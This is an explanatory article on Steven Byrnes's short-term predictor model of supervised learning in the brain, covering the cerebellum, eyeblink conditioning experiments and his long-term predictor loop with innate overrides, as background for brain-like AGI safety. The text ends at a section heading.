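# Steven Byrnes's short-term predictor model and its role in brain-like AGI safety

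## Supervised learning in the brain before the model, 1969 to 2021

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that the brain contains a great many copies of a circuit he called the short-term predictor. Each copy receives a signal showing that an output was due, but this signal arrives too late to be of much use. The circuit learns to send the output a fraction of a second before that signal arrives. Byrnes uses the circuit to explain reflexes and, with some additions, how brains acquire motives. Neuroscientists worked out most of its parts for the cerebellum around 1970, and Byrnes assembled his own version in blog posts in 2020 and 2021.

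Byrnes (2022) introduces the idea in *The short-term predictor* with an example from golf. Someone shouts "Fore!", and half a second later a ball hits a golfer in the face. After enough repetitions, she flinches at the shout without deciding to, because something in her brain has learned to command the flinch before the ball hits.

Byrnes earned a physics PhD at UC Berkeley and worked as a physicist before he moved to AI safety, according to the notes to his talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. In the preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that how to use such a system safely is an open technical problem. Much of the problem concerns motives. Human kindness and guilt rest on innate drives, and Byrnes warns in *Two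 subsystems: Learning & Steering* (2022, revised 2026) that engineers who copied only the brain's learning algorithms would not reproduce those drives. They might instead install a drive to increase a company's bank balance. They also couldn't just write "cure Alzheimer's" into the code as a goal, because the concept of Alzheimer's would be inside a huge learned data structure that nobody can easily read.

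Brains face a similar difficulty, and the flinch is about the simplest example. The innate part of the golfer's brain can detect a blow to the face but has no concept of golf. The part that recognises the shout had to learn everything it contains.

### Two kinds of learning, two subsystems

Supervised learning is learning from a signal that gives the correct output. When a ball hits a golfer, the impact is such a signal, because it shows that the golfer should have flinched a moment earlier. In reinforcement learning, the signal only grades the result, without giving the correct output. A golfer who had to learn this way would have only the pain to learn from, and would have to try ducking, shouting back and standing still until something made the pain less frequent. Supervised learning is faster because each mistake shows which connections to change and in which direction, but it isn't always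 available. When a mathematician's proof fails, no signal specifies the right next step. Byrnes argues that where the correct output can be known afterward, evolution has probably made use of it.

Byrnes also distinguishes systems that learn from scratch from those that don't. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), he defines a system as learning from scratch if its early outputs help the organism no more often than chance would and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights fits the definition, and so does an empty flash drive. The learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the learning rate can all be innate, so the system need not be a blank slate. In a newborn, a flinch circuit that learns from scratch would fire with no useful relation to approaching objects.

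Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to this class and calls it the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which supplies innate reflexes, rewards and teaching signals. In mice, a brainstem detector for approaching birds connects directly to a brainstem circuit for running away. A similar detector could make the golfer flinch at a looming ball, but not at the word "Fore!". Learning determines which neurons represent the word, so the genome cannot specify a connection to them in advance. This division of the brain is a hypothesis, and Byrnes concedes that it is difficult to test in newborns, since an infant has had some four million waking seconds in which to learn by the age of three months.

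### The cerebellum as a supervised learner

Neuroscientists first described a circuit suited to supervised learning in the cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain. People without a cerebellum move slowly and clumsily. Between 1969 and 1971, David Marr, Masao Ito and James Albus each published a theory of how the cerebellum learns, and textbooks now combine the three theories as the Marr-Albus-Ito model.

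The cerebellum receives two sets of fibres, mossy fibres and climbing fibres. Mossy fibres carry information from muscles, joints, skin and the cerebral cortex to granule cells, whose axons, the parallel fibres, run through the branching dendrites of the Purkinje cells. *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (Albus, 1971) uses a figure of about 200,000 parallel fibres for each Purkinje cell. Each Purkinje cell receives only one climbing fibre, which comes from a brainstem nucleus called the inferior olive. In all three theories, the parallel fibres carry the context, meaning the signals from which the cell might learn, and the climbing fibre carries the teaching signal. Learning happens at the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells, which change when the climbing fibre fires.

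The granule cells turn similar contexts into distinct patterns, so a single layer of adjustable synapses can attach different responses to them. Albus simulated 20 mossy fibres feeding 2,000 granule cells, of which only about 1% could fire at once, and found that two nearly identical inputs produced clearly distinguishable patterns.

The three theorists disagreed about the details. Marr (1969), in *A theory of cerebellar cortex*, supposed that the cerebral cortex sends an instruction for each elementary movement through the climbing fibre. During rehearsal the Purkinje cell learns the contexts in which the instruction arrives, and later the context alone can trigger the movement. Marr expected the synapses to strengthen. Albus described the climbing fibre burst in Pavlov's terms, as the unconditioned stimulus. He expected the synapses to weaken, so that the trained cell would pause even "in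 the teacher's absence". Ito treated the climbing fibre as an error signal and the cerebellum as a side path that adjusts what other circuits already do.

Experiments by Ito and others from 1982 onward found weakening. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, report a consensus that this weakening, together with an opposite strengthening when the climbing fibre is silent, is necessary for several kinds of motor learning. They also show why the two changes amount to supervised learning. Let $x_i$ be the activity of parallel fibre $i$, $w_i$ the strength of its synapse, and $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ the firing of the Purkinje cell. Purkinje cells inhibit the cells that carry the cerebellum's output, so that output goes up when $y$ goes down, and learning has to bring $-y$ to some target $t$. The error is $t + y$. Changing each synapse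 in the direction that shrinks the squared error fastest gives

$$\Delta w_i = -2\varepsilon\,(t+y)\,x_i = -2\varepsilon\,(CF - CF_0)\,x_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a learning rate, $CF$ the firing rate of the climbing fibre and $CF_0$ its resting rate. The second step assumes that the climbing fibre's departure from rest encodes the error.

In the golf example, the ball strikes when no flinch is under way, so the climbing fibre fires above its resting rate and the synapses that the shout had activated weaken. At the next shout, the Purkinje cell fires less, its inhibition lifts, and the flinch occurs. Once the flinch is as strong as it should be, the error is zero and learning stops. If the shouts continue but no balls arrive, the climbing fibre fires below its resting rate, the synapses recover, and the flinch fades. The firing rate has little room to fall, however, because the resting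 rate is only about one spike per second.

Kawato and colleagues conclude that the climbing fibre must carry an error, whereas Marr thought it carried the correct output. These views are closer than they sound, because the error is the correct output minus the actual output. The cerebellum's output cells inhibit the inferior olive, and this inhibition performs at least part of the subtraction.

The chemistry of the synapse also suits a delayed teaching signal. According to Kawato and colleagues, parallel fibre activity makes a messenger molecule build up slowly inside the Purkinje cell, peaking after on the order of 100 milliseconds. The climbing fibre's input arrives after about the same delay and lets in a rapid burst of calcium. The synapse weakens only if the two coincide, so the rule selects synapses that were active shortly before the teaching signal.

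### Eyeblink conditioning

The standard laboratory test of these theories uses a milder version of the golfer's flinch. An experimenter plays a tone and, a moment later, blows a puff of air at an animal's eye. The animal blinks at the puff from the start and gradually learns to blink at the tone. In the 1980s researchers found that rabbits with lesions in a small nucleus on the cerebellum's output side could not learn the response, and lost it if they had already learned it. *Cerebellar contribution to the regulation of defensive states*, a 2023 review, reports that mossy fibres carry the tone signal and climbing fibres carry the puff signal, as Albus's theory required. *Dynamic inferior olive activation in a cognitive task* (2025) credits Albus's use of Pavlovian terms with prompting the search for a teaching signal there.

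*Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* reports an experiment on ferrets that shows the learning in single cells. The researchers stimulated the two pathways directly instead of using a tone and puff, and recorded from ten Purkinje cells in the region that controls the eyelid. For seven of the cells, they sent a 0.3-second train of pulses to the mossy fibres, followed 0.02 seconds later by two short bursts to the climbing fibre pathway. They repeated this pairing every 15 seconds for up to four hours, or 960 pairings, until the cell had learned to pause in response to the mossy fibre train.

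Whole animals also learn slowly. *Behavior and Regional Cortical BOLD Signal Fluctuations Are Altered in Adult Rabbits* describes a recent protocol in which rabbits had their whiskers moved for 250 milliseconds and then, after a 500-millisecond gap, received an air puff. This was repeated a hundred times a day for ten days. A blink counted as learned only if it came before the puff. The gap is several times longer than the slow build-up inside the synapse, so something else must retain the cue until the puff arrives.

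These numbers fit the golf example poorly, because people learn to flinch without being hit in the face hundreds of times. Fear conditioning, which depends on the amygdala, takes far fewer trials, and Byrnes later moved the first stage of the golfer's learning to the amygdala.

### Smith predictors

Marr, Albus and Ito left much unexplained about where the teaching signal comes from. The usual answer is "motor error", but Byrnes has never been satisfied with it and asks how the cerebellum would know that a movement was an error. He has found two papers that answer this question.

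The first, *Is the Cerebellum a Smith Predictor?* by Miall, Weir, Wolpert and Stein (1993), takes its name from a device in control engineering. A controller that relies on delayed feedback keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, much as a person in a shower keeps turning the tap because the warm water hasn't arrived yet. A Smith predictor avoids this by using a model of the system under control to predict the result of each command immediately, so the controller can act on the prediction. It also delays a copy of the prediction until the real feedback arrives, then compares the two, so that it corrects only errors the model didn't predict. Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum does this for the limbs, whose signals take time to travel along the nerves. The late feedback can then also serve as the teaching signal. Byrnes considers Harri Valpola's *Learning Anticipatory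 Behaviour Using a Simple Cerebellar Model* (2006) closely related.

Critics of the 1993 model have objected that nothing in the brain naturally supplies a Smith predictor with its training signal. Byrnes replies that the delayed feedback can serve as that signal, provided that a synapse keeps a trace of its recent activity until the feedback arrives. The critics allow for such traces but cite a limit of 200 milliseconds, which Byrnes says is long enough for a signal to arrive from the toes. His reply seems right, since the slow messenger that Kawato and colleagues describe is a trace of the required kind. Byrnes's own objection is that the model is too elaborate, because a circuit that learns to anticipate a signal doesn't need to separate the limb's part of the delay from the nerve's.

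Byrnes developed much the same idea on his own before adding both papers to his 2022 post, which he did only after its first version.

### Byrnes's drafts of 2020 and 2021

In an earlier sketch of the brain, the cortex learned to predict its inputs and used reinforcement learning for its outputs, but nothing learned outputs under supervision. Byrnes (2020), in *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, filled this gap with what he called a "shoulda" signal, as in "you shoulda flinched". He then had to explain why a brain that already has a signal for the correct output would need to learn it instead of acting on the signal directly. His answer was that the signal comes too late. Once a ball has hit someone, it is trivial to work out that they should have flinched, but flinching no longer helps. Flinching in time requires a prediction, and the brain can find the predictive cues only by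 learning. Byrnes first called timing the only good reason for such a circuit but later added others, including that a circuit whose teaching signal is always "you shouldn't have fired" becomes a novelty detector.

Byrnes used "output" and "shoulda" instead of the usual words "prediction" and "error", which had confused him. If a golfer predicts a blow, ducks and escapes it, it is unclear whether her prediction was wrong. His terms avoid the question because they only compare what she did with what she should have done, and in this case both were ducking.

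The learning rule in the post is simple counting. For each context line, it compares how often the line fires just before the shoulda signal with how often it fires overall, and connects the line to the output if the ratio is high. This connects neurons that respond to "Fore!" but not neurons that respond to green grass, which are active before every blow but also for the rest of the afternoon. The rule is cruder than the one Kawato and colleagues derive because it evaluates each line separately, whereas error-driven learning stops as soon as all the lines together give the right output.

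Most of the post describes six toy circuits that use such a module. In one, the cortex and the module work together. A person tired of being hit by balls builds a radar that beeps when one approaches, which gives the module a better cue. In another circuit, they work against each other. People who enjoy being frightened watch a horror film until their amygdala learns that it isn't dangerous, and then they have to find a different film.

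Byrnes's later theory of the cerebellum as a whole grew out of the "accelerator", a circuit whose teaching signal is the cortex's own output. The cortex is capable but slow, because signals have to circulate in it before it settles on an interpretation. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum is closer to a lookup table, and so faster. It can learn to predict the cortex's next command and send that command first. It sometimes guesses wrong, and its learning lags because the cortex it imitates has meanwhile changed. The wiring is simple, since an accelerator can use any cortical output as its teaching signal and send its own signal to the same place, whereas a blink circuit needs a teaching signal about eyes. Marr's 1969 theory was similar, in that the cerebellum learns to anticipate cortical instructions from context.

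In June 2021 he added a correction to the post, saying that he had given the cerebellum too much credit for ducking. He now thought that the amygdala first learns when to duck, but that its response is generally too slow to help until the cerebellum learns to speed it up.

That correction came with a much longer post, Byrnes (2021), *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. Many neuroscientists interpret its short bursts as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. Byrnes argued that different regions receive different dopamine signals, and compared them to the ways a teacher can return a test. An overall grade corresponds to ordinary reward. Separate grades for each page correspond to local rewards, such as those that train only the singing circuits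 of a songbird. Writing in the correct answers corresponds to supervised learning, which Byrnes placed in the amygdala and in parts of the prefrontal cortex and striatum. When the ball hits, the hypothalamus and brainstem determine that the animal should have flinched. A burst of dopamine then serves as the teaching signal, as the climbing fibre does in the cerebellum, and trains the circuit that produces flinching.

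The scheme requires dozens of small zones, one for each innate reaction, each with its own dopamine signal. A 1967 experiment supports the idea of separate zones. Stimulating the amygdala in anaesthetised cats produced sniffing, licking, salivation or aggression, depending on the spot stimulated. Byrnes had found no good evidence for or against the separate signals, but he pointed to an unusual population of dopamine neurons that projects to almost exactly the regions he had in mind.

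The post also extended this account from reflexes to motivation. Merely considering a plan also activates these learned circuits, which predict whether the plan would call for salivating, cringing or a faster heartbeat. The hypothalamus and brainstem cannot process the plan's meaning, but they receive these predictions. If the person is hungry, a prediction of salivation leads them to favor the plan.

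Byrnes has since disowned much of this. In a January 2023 note at the top of the post, he warns of "important errors", and in a comment below it he calls practically all of its neuroanatomy at least partly wrong and its diagrams of circuits linking cortex, striatum and thalamus "pretty bad". He also dropped its account of the reward prediction error, in which one of the supervised circuits predicted the next moment's reward and the brain subtracted that prediction from the actual reward. He no longer remembered why he had believed it. He mostly stands by the arguments about why a brain would benefit from supervised learning and from more than one reward signal, and he still treated learning from scratch as a central concept.

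## The 2022 model: a circuit that learns to act a fraction of a second early

By 2022 Byrnes had reduced the idea to a box with three kinds of connection. Context lines bring in information that might be useful. The output line carries the circuit's guess, which can also trigger an action such as a flinch. The supervisor line delivers the correct answer after a delay. Most of the context can be irrelevant, because the learning rule finds the useful lines and ignores the rest. A real circuit would have many irrelevant lines. Conti and Auger (2024), in *Associative plasticity of granule cell inputs to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, give a figure of up to 175,000 granule cell synapses on one Purkinje cell, a little below Albus's figure.

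### How the circuit picks its cues

The simplest version uses the counting rule from Byrnes's 2020 post, with a look-ahead of 0.3 seconds. Suppose, for example, that a golfer's afternoon is divided into 10,000 short time windows and a ball hits her in 10 of them, a base rate of 0.001. Line A responds to "Fore!" and fires 12 times, 9 of them 0.3 seconds before a blow. That gives 9/12 = 0.75, or 750 times the base rate. Line B responds to green grass and fires 2,000 times, twice before a blow, which gives 0.001, the same as the base rate. The circuit therefore connects only A to the output. On another such afternoon, the golfer would flinch in time for 9 of the 10 blows, and would also flinch 3 times when no ball hits her.

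Counting is unreliable for lines that rarely fire. If 175,000 lines each fired once at random, about 175 of them would happen to fire just before a blow and score a perfect 1.0. A circuit can avoid this by changing each connection only slightly at a time, so that only repeated pairings have a large effect. This may be one reason animals need so many pairings to learn to blink in advance.

Byrnes suggests that neurons do this with a three-factor rule, in which the change in a synapse depends on the activity of the context line, the output and the supervisor, and on their relative timing. One simple rule of this kind is

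$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, x_i(t-\tau)\,\bigl[s(t)-y(t-\tau)\bigr],$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of context line $i$, $y$ the output, $s$ the supervisor, $\tau$ the look-ahead of 0.3 seconds and $\eta$ a learning rate. This is the error-driven rule that Kawato and colleagues derive for the cerebellum, with the delay written in and the sign reversed, so that a miss strengthens the synapse and a false alarm weakens it.

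### Misses and false alarms

Three needless flinches cost a golfer very little, while one missed ball could cost her a tooth. Byrnes points out that a predictor can allow for this by learning faster from one kind of mistake than from the other. Suppose that a blow follows a certain cue with probability $p$, and let $y$ be the output after that cue, between 0 and 1. Each time a blow follows, the output rises by a fraction $a$ of its distance from 1. Each time none follows, it falls by a fraction $b$ of its distance from 0. It settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

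$$p\,a\,(1-y) = (1-p)\,b\,y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = \frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)} .$$

For a cue with $p = 0.1$, the output settles at 0.1 if $a = b$ and at 0.5 if $a = 9b$. If the golfer flinches whenever the output exceeds 0.4, she flinches only in the second case, although the chance of a blow is the same in both. The circuit responds to even a very small chance of a blow when $a$ is much larger than $b$, and only to a nearly certain blow when $a$ is much smaller.

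Several predictors can also share a supervisor and differ only in this ratio. If the supervisor's signal varies in size, as a reward does, the predictors with a high ratio settle near the largest rewards and those with a low ratio near the smallest. Together they represent the spread of likely rewards as well as the average. This is called distributional learning, and Byrnes cites measurements of dopamine neurons by DeepMind and collaborators as evidence that the brain uses it to predict reward. Extrapolating from this one case, he suspects that nearly all the brain's short-term predictors use it.

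### Comparison with reflexes and reinforcement learning

A hardwired flinch works from birth, whereas a predictor usually has to learn from blows. But with a predictor, someone who keeps hitting his head in a particular cave can learn to flinch there, even if none of his ancestors ever saw the cave. He can also learn to flinch at the sight of a golf swing, or because he knows a room has a low ceiling. A hardwired circuit can't use such cues, for the same reason it can't respond to the word "Fore!". Byrnes thinks animals have both kinds of circuit.

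A predictor also learns faster than a reinforcement learner, but it can't learn at all where no signal supplies the correct output.

One commenter on Byrnes's post asked why evolution couldn't hardwire a few of a predictor's starting weights, so that the flinch works at birth and learning then improves it. Byrnes had no strong objection in principle, but said he would bet against it in humans. He offered a possible example from fruit flies, where some output neurons of a learning circuit receive extra inputs that seem to bypass the stage that scrambles the context. Those inputs might let the neurons do a bit better than chance from birth.

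The commenter's example was the Virginia opossum, which is born after 11 to 13 days of gestation, climbs into its mother's pouch and latches onto one of 13 teats. This behavior seemed too complicated to be a reflex and happened too early to have been learned. Byrnes replied that infant rats whose cortex had been surgically removed appeared to suckle normally in a 1982 study, and that finding a teat might take little more than following a smell and turning at random when blocked. This is a good reply for the cortex, but removing the cortex leaves the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which Byrnes also believes learn from scratch.

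They also disagreed about the bouba/kiki effect, the tendency to match the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. A study found the effect in four-month-olds, and the commenter doubted that infants could have had enough shared experience to learn it. Byrnes answered that infants share human bodies and brainstems, and that the brainstem might make both sharp objects and sharp noises unpleasant. The study had only 12 infants, after excluding 13 others, so it is weak evidence for either side.

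This was one instance of a larger dispute over whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announced his latest revision of the series, Byrnes lists who he thinks would agree or disagree with him. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly supports the idea. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the mind. Other opponents speak of "evolutionary pretraining" and compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution trained before birth, an idea the commenter's predictor applies in a modest form.

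Byrnes argues that partial pre-wiring wouldn't affect his main conclusions, since almost all the information in the adult network would still come from learning. He is right about the predictor, because better starting weights don't remove the need for a supervisor. Innate modules for concepts would be a more serious problem. If the genome could mark the neurons that represent "friend", for example, innate circuits could connect to them directly and would need predictors much less.

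### The cerebellum as a way to save time

The cerebellum is Byrnes's main example of a short-term predictor. He thinks it monitors many signals in the nervous system and learns to send the same signals early. His 2020 "accelerator" did this for the cortex's output, and his 2022 theory adds signals from the body. If the cerebellum predicts from context that a position-sensing nerve will fire in 0.3 seconds, it sends that signal now, to the same destination. Both kinds of signal are slow to arrive, so sending them early saves the brain time, though it causes occasional errors. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Many parts of the brain are involved in prediction* presents a neuroscientist's similar view that the cerebellum uses supervised learning to predict roughly the next 300 milliseconds.

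Byrnes estimates that the human cerebellum contains about 300,000 predictors. He divides its roughly 15 million Purkinje cells by 50, assuming that groups of about 50 share one supervisor and pool their output. The group size comes from mice, and Byrnes couldn't quickly find a human figure. The pooling assumption is plausible. Goldstein, Brown and Raman (2026) found in *Representations of Subsecond Duration-Based Timing by Complex Spike Synchrony* that individual Purkinje cells respond to climbing fibres too rarely to indicate the interval between two touches reliably, but that the number of cells responding together does track it.

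The teaching signal in this theory is the later signal that the cerebellum is trying to predict. When a ball hits the golfer, innate circuits determine that she should have flinched. When the cerebellum predicts a nerve signal, the nerve soon provides the correct answer, so no innate circuit has to determine it. When the cerebellum predicts a command from the cortex, the teaching signal is itself a product of learning.

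Learning to predict a later signal avoids a difficulty that Raymond and Medina (2018) describe in *Computational Principles of Supervised Learning in the Cerebellum*. A tennis player can see where the ball landed, but not what each muscle should have done. The later signal is already in exactly the form the circuit needs to learn from. The drawback is that the circuit can only copy, so if the cortex issues a clumsy command, the cerebellum learns to issue the same clumsy command sooner.

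Another reader asked Byrnes how this would work in a feedback loop, which could become unstable if the cerebellum sent a signal so early that its effects came back before the original signal was due. Byrnes had assumed that the look-ahead is always shorter than the feedback delay. He suggested that each kind of signal might have its own preset look-ahead, or that the look-ahead might lengthen millisecond by millisecond as long as the predictions stayed accurate. He called this idle speculation. He hasn't simulated the theory, and he says little else in his series depends on it, because people can live independently without a cerebellum.

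His other main example is the cortex, which constantly predicts what a person is about to see, hear and feel, and corrects itself when the actual input arrives. This is how someone opening a closet can tell at once that somebody has oiled the hinge. Byrnes thinks most of a person's knowledge of the world comes from this kind of learning. But learning from prediction errors cannot choose actions. A person who predicts that she will sing and then sings is correct, but she would be just as correct if she predicted that she would dance and then danced. Accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one to the other, so the brain also needs rewards and teaching signals from the Steering Subsystem.

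### Timing in the cerebellum

Byrnes's toy circuit always predicts 0.3 seconds ahead, but a useful flinch has to fit the delay between a particular cue and a particular blow. The Purkinje cell itself seems to store this delay. In older theories, different granule cells fire at different moments after the cue, and the Purkinje cell learns which ones are active at the right moment. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, bypassed the granule cells in ferrets by stimulating the parallel fibres directly, and the Purkinje cells still learned well-timed pauses. According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, the pause was deepest 75 milliseconds before the climbing fibre signal was due, whatever the training interval. Blocking the neighbouring inhibitory cells didn't disturb the timing. *Quantitative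 properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* reports that a trained cell pauses in the same way whether the parallel fibre input lasts 20 milliseconds or several hundred.

Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026), in *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, tried to isolate the learning further by using slices of mouse cerebellum, where the rest of the brain can't contribute. Ten Purkinje cells that received parallel fibre and climbing fibre stimulation together came to fire less during the parallel fibre input. Six cells that received only the parallel fibre stimulation showed no significant change. However, the pauses weren't timed to the interval, possibly because the recordings were too short.

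How the cells store what they learn is also less clear than it used to seem. Gornov, Moulin and colleagues reviewed 74 animal studies in *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (2026) and concluded that weakened synapses alone can't account for the learning. Only three of the studies both intervened in Purkinje cell function and measured the cells. Byrnes's model is compatible with several storage mechanisms because it mainly specifies what the circuit learns.

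The model requires synapses to allow for error signals that arrive late. *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences* reports that in early slice experiments, synapses weakened most when the parallel fibres fired 250 to 300 milliseconds before the climbing fibre. Suvrathan and colleagues (2016), in *Timing Rules for Synaptic Plasticity Matched to Behavioral Function*, found that the best interval varies by region. In the flocculus, which helps control eye movements, it is about 120 milliseconds, which matches the time error signals take to arrive there. So at least one region seems to have a preset interval, as Byrnes had guessed.

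Critics of the 1993 Smith predictor doubt that a synapse can learn from a teaching signal delayed by more than 200 milliseconds. Byrnes says that later experiments suggest this was never a hard limit, and the slice results support him.

The cerebellum may also be able to predict much further ahead. Garcia-Garcia, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*, recorded from mice as they learned to expect water after a delay. Many granule cells developed activity that ramped up at different rates until the water came, and the ramps lengthened when the delay did. So a synapse whose learning reaches back only 150 milliseconds could still use a context line that tracks how many seconds have passed.

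### What the climbing fibres teach

*Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning* (Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues, 2024) tested whether climbing fibres act as the supervisor. Mice normally learn to blink at a flash of light if a puff of air to the eye follows it. In some mice, the researchers replaced the puff with a laser that activated the climbing fibres. The laser hardly moved the eyelid, yet the mice learned to blink at the flash, and they blinked later when the interval between flash and laser grew from 300 to 500 milliseconds. In four other mice, a laser silenced the climbing fibres during each puff. These mice still blinked at the puff but never learned to anticipate it, while four controls learned normally.

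The light-sensitive protein that Silva and colleagues had used to activate the climbing fibres provided further evidence by accident, because it weakened the fibres' response to a puff even with the laser off. Six mice with the protein couldn't learn from puffs at all, while four mice that received a fifth of the dose learned normally. The groups were small, but the effects were large. Silva and colleagues also made six mice blink by stimulating granule cells, and these mice learned nothing, so the blink itself isn't the teaching signal.

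Climbing fibres aren't the only source of signals that guide learning in the cerebellum. In *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* (2014), Kimpo and colleagues studied the reflex that moves the eyes to keep an image steady when the head turns. Climbing fibres seemed to contribute to learning when training strengthened the reflex, but not when training weakened it. Raymond and Medina also review evidence that the output of Purkinje cells can guide learning.

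None of this establishes what information the climbing fibres carry, which is the distinctive part of Byrnes's theory. Some evidence is consistent with his account. *Cerebellar control of targeted tongue movements* (2025) reports that climbing fibre responses increased when a lick port moved unexpectedly, and that the animals then adjusted their tongues. The study interprets the responses as a mismatch between expected and actual sensation, much like the one a Smith predictor would produce.

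Other recordings look more like reinforcement learning. Hull's *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* (2020) describes a 2015 experiment by Ohmae and Medina on blinking in mice. Climbing fibres responded more to an unexpected puff than to an expected one, even when the mouse had failed to blink at the cue. After training they also responded to the cue, and their activity dropped when an expected puff didn't come. This pattern fits temporal-difference learning, in which the error is a change in what the animal expects, so a reliable cue produces an error signal before the puff arrives. Supervised learning could explain the weaker response to expected puffs if the cerebellum had produced an output too small to close the eye but large enough to inhibit the source of the climbing fibres. The response to the cue is harder to explain that way.

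Hull also describes experiments in which mice released a lever to earn a reward. The climbing fibres were most active at correct releases, which rules out a pure motor-error signal. They also became more active when an expected reward failed to arrive, whereas an ordinary temporal-difference signal would have dropped. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, a 2026 review, concludes that climbing fibres carry different information in different tasks.

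The largest of these data sets comes from *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning* (Hoang, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025). They recorded climbing fibre input to 6,445 Purkinje cells in 17 mice that had to lick after one tone and not after another. They then fitted a reinforcement learning model to the mice's behavior to estimate how much better or worse than expected each trial turned out. One component of the climbing fibre activity appeared mainly when mice licked after the wrong tone, and it was strongest when the outcome was worse than expected, with a coefficient of −0.85. Rewards and prediction errors were correlated at 0.78, so it is hard to tell which of the two the fibres follow. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) goes further and treats climbing fibre input as a negative reward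 signal that teaches Purkinje cells which actions to avoid.

Byrnes could reply that the cerebellum learns to send reward signals early too. But if any signal can train the cerebellum, recordings of climbing fibres alone will hardly ever count against his theory. Tracing where the output goes would be a better test, because on his account a predictor's output goes to the same place as the signal that trains it, only sooner. In Hoang and colleagues' model, a reward error trains a command to lick, so the training signal and the output are different signals. If most of the cerebellum works like that, Byrnes is wrong about what it is for.

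## Innate overrides and predictions minutes ahead, 2022 to 2026

A flinch needs only a fraction of a second's warning, but other useful reactions need much more. Someone who starts making digestive enzymes ten minutes before lunch will digest it faster, but nothing in his body can confirm that lunch is coming until he eats it. Byrnes discusses such cases in the fifth post of his series, which he published in 2022 and last revised in June 2026. The circuit in the fourth post has no overrides. In the fifth, he connects a short-term predictor to an innate circuit that can override it, and he calls the whole loop a long-term predictor.

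Byrnes's main example is the control of digestive enzymes, though he admits that he knows nothing about how the body really does this. The predictor outputs a rate of enzyme production to a switch. The switch's output sets the actual rate and also returns to the predictor as its teaching signal. Most of the time the switch is in defer-to-predictor mode and passes on the predictor's output. Innate circuitry flips it to override mode in two situations. If the person is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry increases production, whatever the predictor's output. If production has continued for a long time and no food has come, it stops production. Byrnes expects that a real brain would blend the predictor's output with the innate signal in varying proportions.

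### What the loop learns

Let $y(t)$ be the predictor's output and $R$ the innate signal. The predictor still looks only 0.3 seconds ahead, so it learns to match whatever leaves the switch 0.3 seconds later:

$$\text{target for } y(t)=\begin{cases}R & \text{if the switch is in override mode at } t+0.3\text{ s}\\ y(t+0.3\text{ s}) & \text{if it is in defer-to-predictor mode.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that $R = 10$ and that each update moves the output halfway to its target, a learning rate of 0.5. In the simplest case, the context never changes, as when a worm-like animal digs through uniform sand. In defer-to-predictor mode the output equals its own target, so only overrides change it. If each override causes a single update, the output just before successive overrides is 0, 5, 7.5 and 8.75.

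Several readers asked how a circuit that looks 0.3 seconds ahead could predict anything minutes ahead. Byrnes answered that the same context always produces the same output. If an override raises the output for digging, the output will be higher the next time the animal digs, whether the next override is 0.3 seconds or four minutes away.

When the overrides vary, the output settles at their average. One reader objected that the output also affects which override comes next, because the innate circuit sends a stop signal only after the predictor has signaled for too many enzymes. Byrnes replied with an example in which an output of 2 leads to an override of 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the other 10%. The average override is 1, so the output drifts down. At 1.8, the split is 85 to 15 and the average is 1.5. At 1.7, the split is 83 to 17 and the average is also 1.7, so the drift stops. The output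 can therefore match the average override even when it influences the overrides. But the reader was right that this isn't prediction in the ordinary sense, and Byrnes conceded that the word usually suggests an event that would happen regardless of the prediction.

Byrnes takes his human example from the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood at the top of a 12-foot ladder until his terror suddenly disappeared after about 15 minutes, and from then on he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes suggests that the fear predictors kept sending the same output because the situation hardly changed. Eventually an innate circuit overrode them because nothing was happening, and the resulting error retrained them. Byrnes thinks Burns probably stayed up for at least 5 or 10 seconds after he calmed down, and would be less confident of a lasting cure if Burns had left the ladder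 at once. One anecdote is little evidence, but a therapist could test whether staying briefly after the fear stops makes the cure more likely to last.

If the context changes, a predictor also learns between overrides. Suppose that an earlier context always gives way to a later one, and that the override follows. The output for the earlier context moves toward the output for the later one, and then the output for the later one moves toward 10. Just before each update, the outputs are:

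| Occasion | Earlier context | Later context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.75 |

The earlier context lags because it has nothing to learn until the later one has learned something.

### The sweater

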